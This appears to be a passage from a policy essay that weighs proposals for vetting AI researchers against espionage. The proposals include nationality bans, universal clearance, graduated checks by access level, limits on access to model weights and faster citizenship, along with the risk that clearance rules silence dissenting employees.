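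An investigator would have learned far more from Ding's undisclosed employers, and from the recorder and standing offer from abroad that Alfozan allegedly had, than from where the two men were born. Immigration status would also have been a poor guide, because the June order's definition of a foreign person would have covered Ghandali, who was on a student visa, but not Alfozan.

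## Proposals for vetting AI researchers and the evidence behind them

Nobody has yet tried any of the main proposals for vetting AI researchers across a whole laboratory. Their supporters rely on argument, interviews and experience from other industries. Some proposals would exclude people by nationality, some would investigate everyone, and others would arrange the work so that less depends on trusting any one person.

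### Excluding people by nationality

In January 2026 a group of senators called for a ban on Chinese citizens at the national laboratories, the 17 research centres that the Department of Energy oversees. Paul Dabbar, who had managed the laboratories during Trump's first term, had asked the Senate to consider a broader ban, on nationals of all adversary countries, at a hearing in February 2025, published as the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk* (2025). The three nuclear weapons laboratories already had such a ban, and he proposed extending it to the rest.

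Dabbar told the senators that Chinese law requires every citizen to hand over information when the state demands it. On this view, even an honest researcher could be forced to comply, and a background check could not predict it. Dabbar also complained that the existing rules left officials and laboratory staff too much discretion, which a ban would remove. The committee's chairman, Mike Lee, added that former researchers at the laboratories were now helping China develop hypersonic missiles and advanced submarines.

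The laboratories also do much open science, including astrophysics, so a ban at all 17 would exclude many people who would never have seen classified information. Senator Martin Heinrich pointed out that Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe had come to the Manhattan Project from countries that were at war with the United States. His example supports admitting people after individual checks rather than without any, since the Army looked most closely at recent arrivals from Axis territory.

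Amy Kremer, who chairs Humans First, a group campaigning for democratic oversight of AI, has the same worry about AI companies. Mint's *AI national security threat* quotes her argument that a spy need not steal a whole model to learn something useful, such as what a company is working on and who its partners are. She is right, but an employee of any nationality could pass on such information.

A ban on Chinese citizens works well only if citizenship shows who can be coerced. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from the company Gladstone AI, treats Chinese espionage as a severe threat but gives evidence against this assumption. Intelligence professionals told Harris and Harris that Chinese officials pressure people through their relatives and property in China, starting with a relative's healthcare or career and sometimes going as far as imprisonment.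 These sources said the targets include American citizens of Chinese origin. A ban on Chinese citizens would therefore miss a naturalised engineer whose parents live in Shanghai and exclude a Chinese citizen whose whole family has emigrated.

Their most vivid evidence is a story from an unnamed former national security executive, who said that Chinese students in a Berkeley dormitory panicked during a power cut in the Oakland area because they had to check in with the authorities at set times. If the story is accurate, it shows that China watched some students closely, but not that any of them had passed on secrets.

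Suspecting people because of their ethnicity as well as their citizenship would catch more of those under pressure, but it would also flag a far larger number of innocent people. Anna Puglisi, a former national counterintelligence officer for East Asia who testified alongside Dabbar, said the government had to both counter China's efforts to exploit its diaspora and protect the rights of people of Chinese ethnicity in the United States.

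### Clearing everyone on a national project

Harris and Harris spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including laboratory staff and intelligence professionals. They wanted the government to be ready to back a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every task, and to require security clearances for everyone who worked on it. Under their plan, investigators would ask applicants where they had travelled and where their families lived, and then verify the answers. Employees would agree to have their communications monitored and hand over their personal phones and laptops for review.

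They would include everyone because valuable secrets can spread in conversation. Researchers told them that a single insight about algorithms could let a rival train a leading model ten times more efficiently, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. If so, guarding the model weights is not enough, since a junior researcher who overhears such an insight could cost the laboratory billions of dollars by passing it on.

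Harris and Harris considered the ordinary clearance process too slow and too limited. Investigators do not use advertising data from phones, the dark web or foreign sources in the original language, and they can miss a criminal record when someone moves to another county. Harris and Harris proposed that the government instead certify private checks, probably through an executive order that would also let laboratories hire and dismiss people based on the results.

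For researchers from abroad, they suggested "aggressively expanding" limited access authorisations, which let some non-citizens see secrets under a narrow exception. Issuing more would do little for Chinese researchers unless the President also let officials show them secrets that the government would not release to China.

The plan depends on enough of the best researchers agreeing to these checks and passing them. Harris and Harris reported one senior researcher's estimate that well over half of the researchers at leading laboratories were foreign-born. They accepted that strict security would slow the work, and that the United States could lose its lead through too much security as well as through theft. They also wrote that the government had legal tools for dealing with researchers who failed the checks, but the description of those tools is blacked out, so readers cannot judge whether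 the tools would work.

Harris and Harris also claimed that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American laboratory. They rely heavily on the judgment of unnamed former officials for this claim, and some of their other evidence concerns weaknesses that clearance would not fix. For example, a former OpenAI researcher described two software flaws that together would have let someone copy the company's most valuable weights undetected. He said managers knew about them and left them unfixed for months.

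### Matching the check to the access

Khawam and Schnabel, writing in Just Security, argued for graduated vetting, with roughly three levels:

| What the employee can do | Check |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Immigration status and a search of government lists |
| Question unreleased models, or test models for weapons and hacking abilities | A review of the person's travel, business ties and other contacts with particular countries |
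| Move raw model weights, or switch off a model's safeguards | A more rigorous investigation; for the most sensitive jobs, a detailed questionnaire, continuous vetting and the criteria used for government clearances |

The SL5 Task Force, which has written a standard for AI security, also proposes graduated vetting, along with monitoring and access controls. The AEC had to sort its contractors' jobs in a similar way from 1952.

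The scheme's main attraction is that most employees would face very little checking, and a Chinese or Iranian researcher would have a way to show that he could be trusted. But it depends on the company knowing which jobs are dangerous. If important insights spread in ten-minute conversations, a job title is a poor guide to what someone knows. The middle level could also become very large, because at a company where most researchers use unreleased models every day, most of them would need to have their foreign contacts reviewed.

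Khawam and Schnabel also suggested that the government could withhold sensitive counterintelligence information and give the laboratory only a recommendation about access. This would protect sources and avoid the California rule that lets a job candidate see an outside firm's report. But it would repeat a serious fault of the AEC's system, because the employee could not correct a file he had never seen. He might be worse off than an AEC employee, since a company acting on a confidential recommendation would not necessarily have to give him a hearing.

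### Limiting what one person can reach

A laboratory can also reduce the potential damage from untrustworthy employees without identifying them. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites five people familiar with OpenAI's practices who said that anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects. One of them said that an executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers in August 2026 to work on its security infrastructure. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in defending itself against insiders, criminals and foreign states.

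An invented example shows why limiting access can matter more than vetting. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 employees would steal the model weights if he could reach them. If *n* people have access, the chance that at least one of them is a thief is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^*n*

| | 1,000 people have access | 100 people have access |
|---|---:|---:|
| No vetting | 63% | 10% |
| Vetting removes half of the thieves | 39% | 5% |

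In this example, cutting the number of people with access by 90% leaves far fewer thieves with access than vetting that catches half of them. It also makes stolen passwords less useful to outside hackers, which no background check can do. The example assumes thieves are spread evenly among the staff. A real spy would try to get one of the 100 sensitive posts, so those posts would still need careful vetting.

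This approach works only if a company can divide its research without slowing it too much. General Groves did so during the war, over the objections of some of his physicists. AI companies are under commercial pressure to move quickly. Will DePue, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that the leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Harris and Harris suggested that the government support better software for working under high security, so that researchers would lose less time. Limits on access also don't stop an employee who leaves from using or sharing what he remembers.

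According to The Straits Times' *Help wanted*, the leading AI companies have also begun hiring counterintelligence staff to look for spies, and most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and about $500,000 a year. A former CIA officer told the newspaper that she teaches executives to recognise apparently chance meetings, at a gym or a coffee shop, that may be attempts to recruit or blackmail them. A vetting scheme that concentrates on foreign engineers would overlook executives, who have some of the widest access in a company.

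### Faster citizenship

Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI has urged faster citizenship for key staff, whereas the usual proposals take a researcher's immigration status as fixed and deal with whether to let him in. With faster citizenship, a researcher from India or China who might otherwise wait a decade or more could apply for a clearance much sooner. A laboratory would keep his skills, and he would have a stronger reason to stay in the United States.

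Citizenship makes a person eligible for a clearance, but it does not make their relatives and property abroad less vulnerable to pressure. The proposal therefore assumes that investigators can assess those ties well once the citizenship rule no longer excludes the person. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan weeks before his citizenship interview. If he did what prosecutors allege, becoming a citizen would not have made him safer to employ. Congress would also have to decide who counts as key staff. If companies decided, they would have great power over foreign employees who wanted to change jobs.

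### What the government has offered

On 5 June 2026, a week before the order to Anthropic, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Defense Department, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency (NSA) until 3 October to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the most advanced AI. The partnerships "may include" sharing intelligence about threats, jointly testing AI systems, better protecting data centres and "assisting with personnel vetting".

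Trump's memorandum therefore required the agencies to develop partnerships but not to include vetting in them, and companies could decline. It did not specify which employees the government would help to check, what records officials would search or who would make the final decision. It also included the standard clause that it creates no rights enforceable against the government, so an employee who lost a job because of official advice could not rely on the memorandum in court.

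No agency appears to have announced any help with vetting by early December. This is only weak evidence that no agency helped, because counterintelligence work is usually secret and Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details of a new government process for advanced AI were confidential.

The agencies' public work with AI companies has mostly concerned models rather than staff. In August the NSA was taking a key role in a voluntary programme for testing models, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). On 3 December officials met the six companies that had signed a voluntary AI safety accord with the White House. The commitments listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* include an outside auditor of model safety by the end of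 December and minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027. None of the listed commitments mentions vetting employees.

A rule could still come from the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials who have 120 days to report to Trump on the risks of AI. The group's charter proposes examining whether laboratories should have to report security breaches to the government, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. One of the group's vice chairs runs the Office of Personnel Management, which is legally responsible for many background investigations.

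For now, each company decides how thoroughly to vet its staff. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) objected to this in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, arguing that the federal government must treat the security of the leading laboratories as a national security responsibility.

### How well the atomic comparison fits

Atomic scientists worked under conditions that do not exist in AI, but people who want clearance for AI researchers often point to the Manhattan Project, and some have called for a new one.

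After 1946 the AEC controlled nearly all the work a weapons physicist was trained to do. An AI researcher who fails a check at one company can go to a competitor or a university, or leave the country. A refusal would hurt him less than it hurt an atomic scientist. It would also provide less protection, because he could use what he knows for his next employer. If Congress required clearance at every leading American laboratory, his position would be closer to a physicist's in 1946, but he could still go abroad. Khawam and Schnabel note that China has tried to recruit leading researchers who have no ties to the country. A ban on AI work abroad, like the one Congress placed on producing fissionable material in 1946, would be much harder to write because so many ordinary businesses use AI.

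Much of the knowledge needed to build AI is also already public, or known to people who change jobs. Harris and Harris say that the Chinese company DeepSeek published three fairly simple techniques that made its training more than ten times as efficient. They conclude that American companies should keep similar discoveries secret. But DeepSeek's example also suggests that competitors can find such techniques without stealing them. An eight-month clearance process may be too slow to protect a discovery that stays secret for only six months.

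Model weights fit the atomic comparison better. A country that stole a bomb design still needed uranium or plutonium and the factories to make it, whereas someone who copies the weights can use the model as soon as they have enough computer chips. Nobody can memorize the weights, so controls on copying can protect them in a way that they can't protect an idea. This supports strict checks for the few people who can move the weights much more strongly than it supports clearance for everyone.

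Immigrants helped build both the atomic bomb and AI. The Army checked the Manhattan Project's scientists when they joined, but AI companies built an international workforce before anyone required such checks. A clearance rule introduced now would stop researchers who lost access from learning new secrets, but it could also give them a reason to take what they already know elsewhere, as Qian Xuesen did when he returned to China.

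The government could reduce this danger by applying the rule first to new employees and new projects, or by letting existing staff keep their access while they are investigated. Either choice would also let any spy already on staff keep access for longer.

### Clearance and dissent

Employees of AI companies who sign open letters, as some did in July 2026, already risk their jobs. If they also needed a clearance, they would depend on the goodwill of officials as well as their employer's. The idea that this would silence some of them is an inference from the atomic period, since no leading AI company has yet required clearance for its whole staff.

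The inference has some basis. The AEC's formal charges against Oppenheimer included advice he had given on the hydrogen bomb, and even federal employees against whom investigators had found nothing avoided political conversations. Outside bodies have little power to review a clearance decision, so an official could punish a critic and give a foreign relative or an old debt as the reason. In 2026 the government was in open dispute with Anthropic over military uses of AI, and employees who needed the government's approval to work might have hesitated to side with their company in public.

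There is also evidence that clearance does not always deter criticism. Hundreds of people at Los Alamos signed the 1954 petition for Oppenheimer, although the AEC could have reopened their files. Today's guidelines do not make criticism of the government a ground for refusing clearance. Clearance might even help some critics. One former researcher told Harris and Harris that AI laboratories were trying to crack down on technical staff they suspected of talking to the government. Employees with clearances could at least discuss secret work with officials allowed to hear about it.

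Companies can also punish critics without a clearance system. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, allegedly for leaking sensitive information, after he had written an internal memo criticising its security. Other employees had warned OpenAI's leaders about weak security since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. If a clearance rule made such employees keep quiet, it could leave a laboratory less secure.

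The number of people at risk of being silenced would depend on how many needed a clearance. If everyone did, anyone who signed an open letter could lose the right to work on the project. With graduated vetting, the government could put this pressure on only a small group, but they would be the people who knew most about the weights and safeguards and whom the public had most reason to hear from.

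Congress could pass a law to protect whistleblowers at AI companies. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin saw signs that such protection might win the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto, though he was less sure of this than of support for tighter export controls. A law that only stopped companies from firing critics would do little for an employee whose job required a clearance, because officials could revoke the clearance instead.
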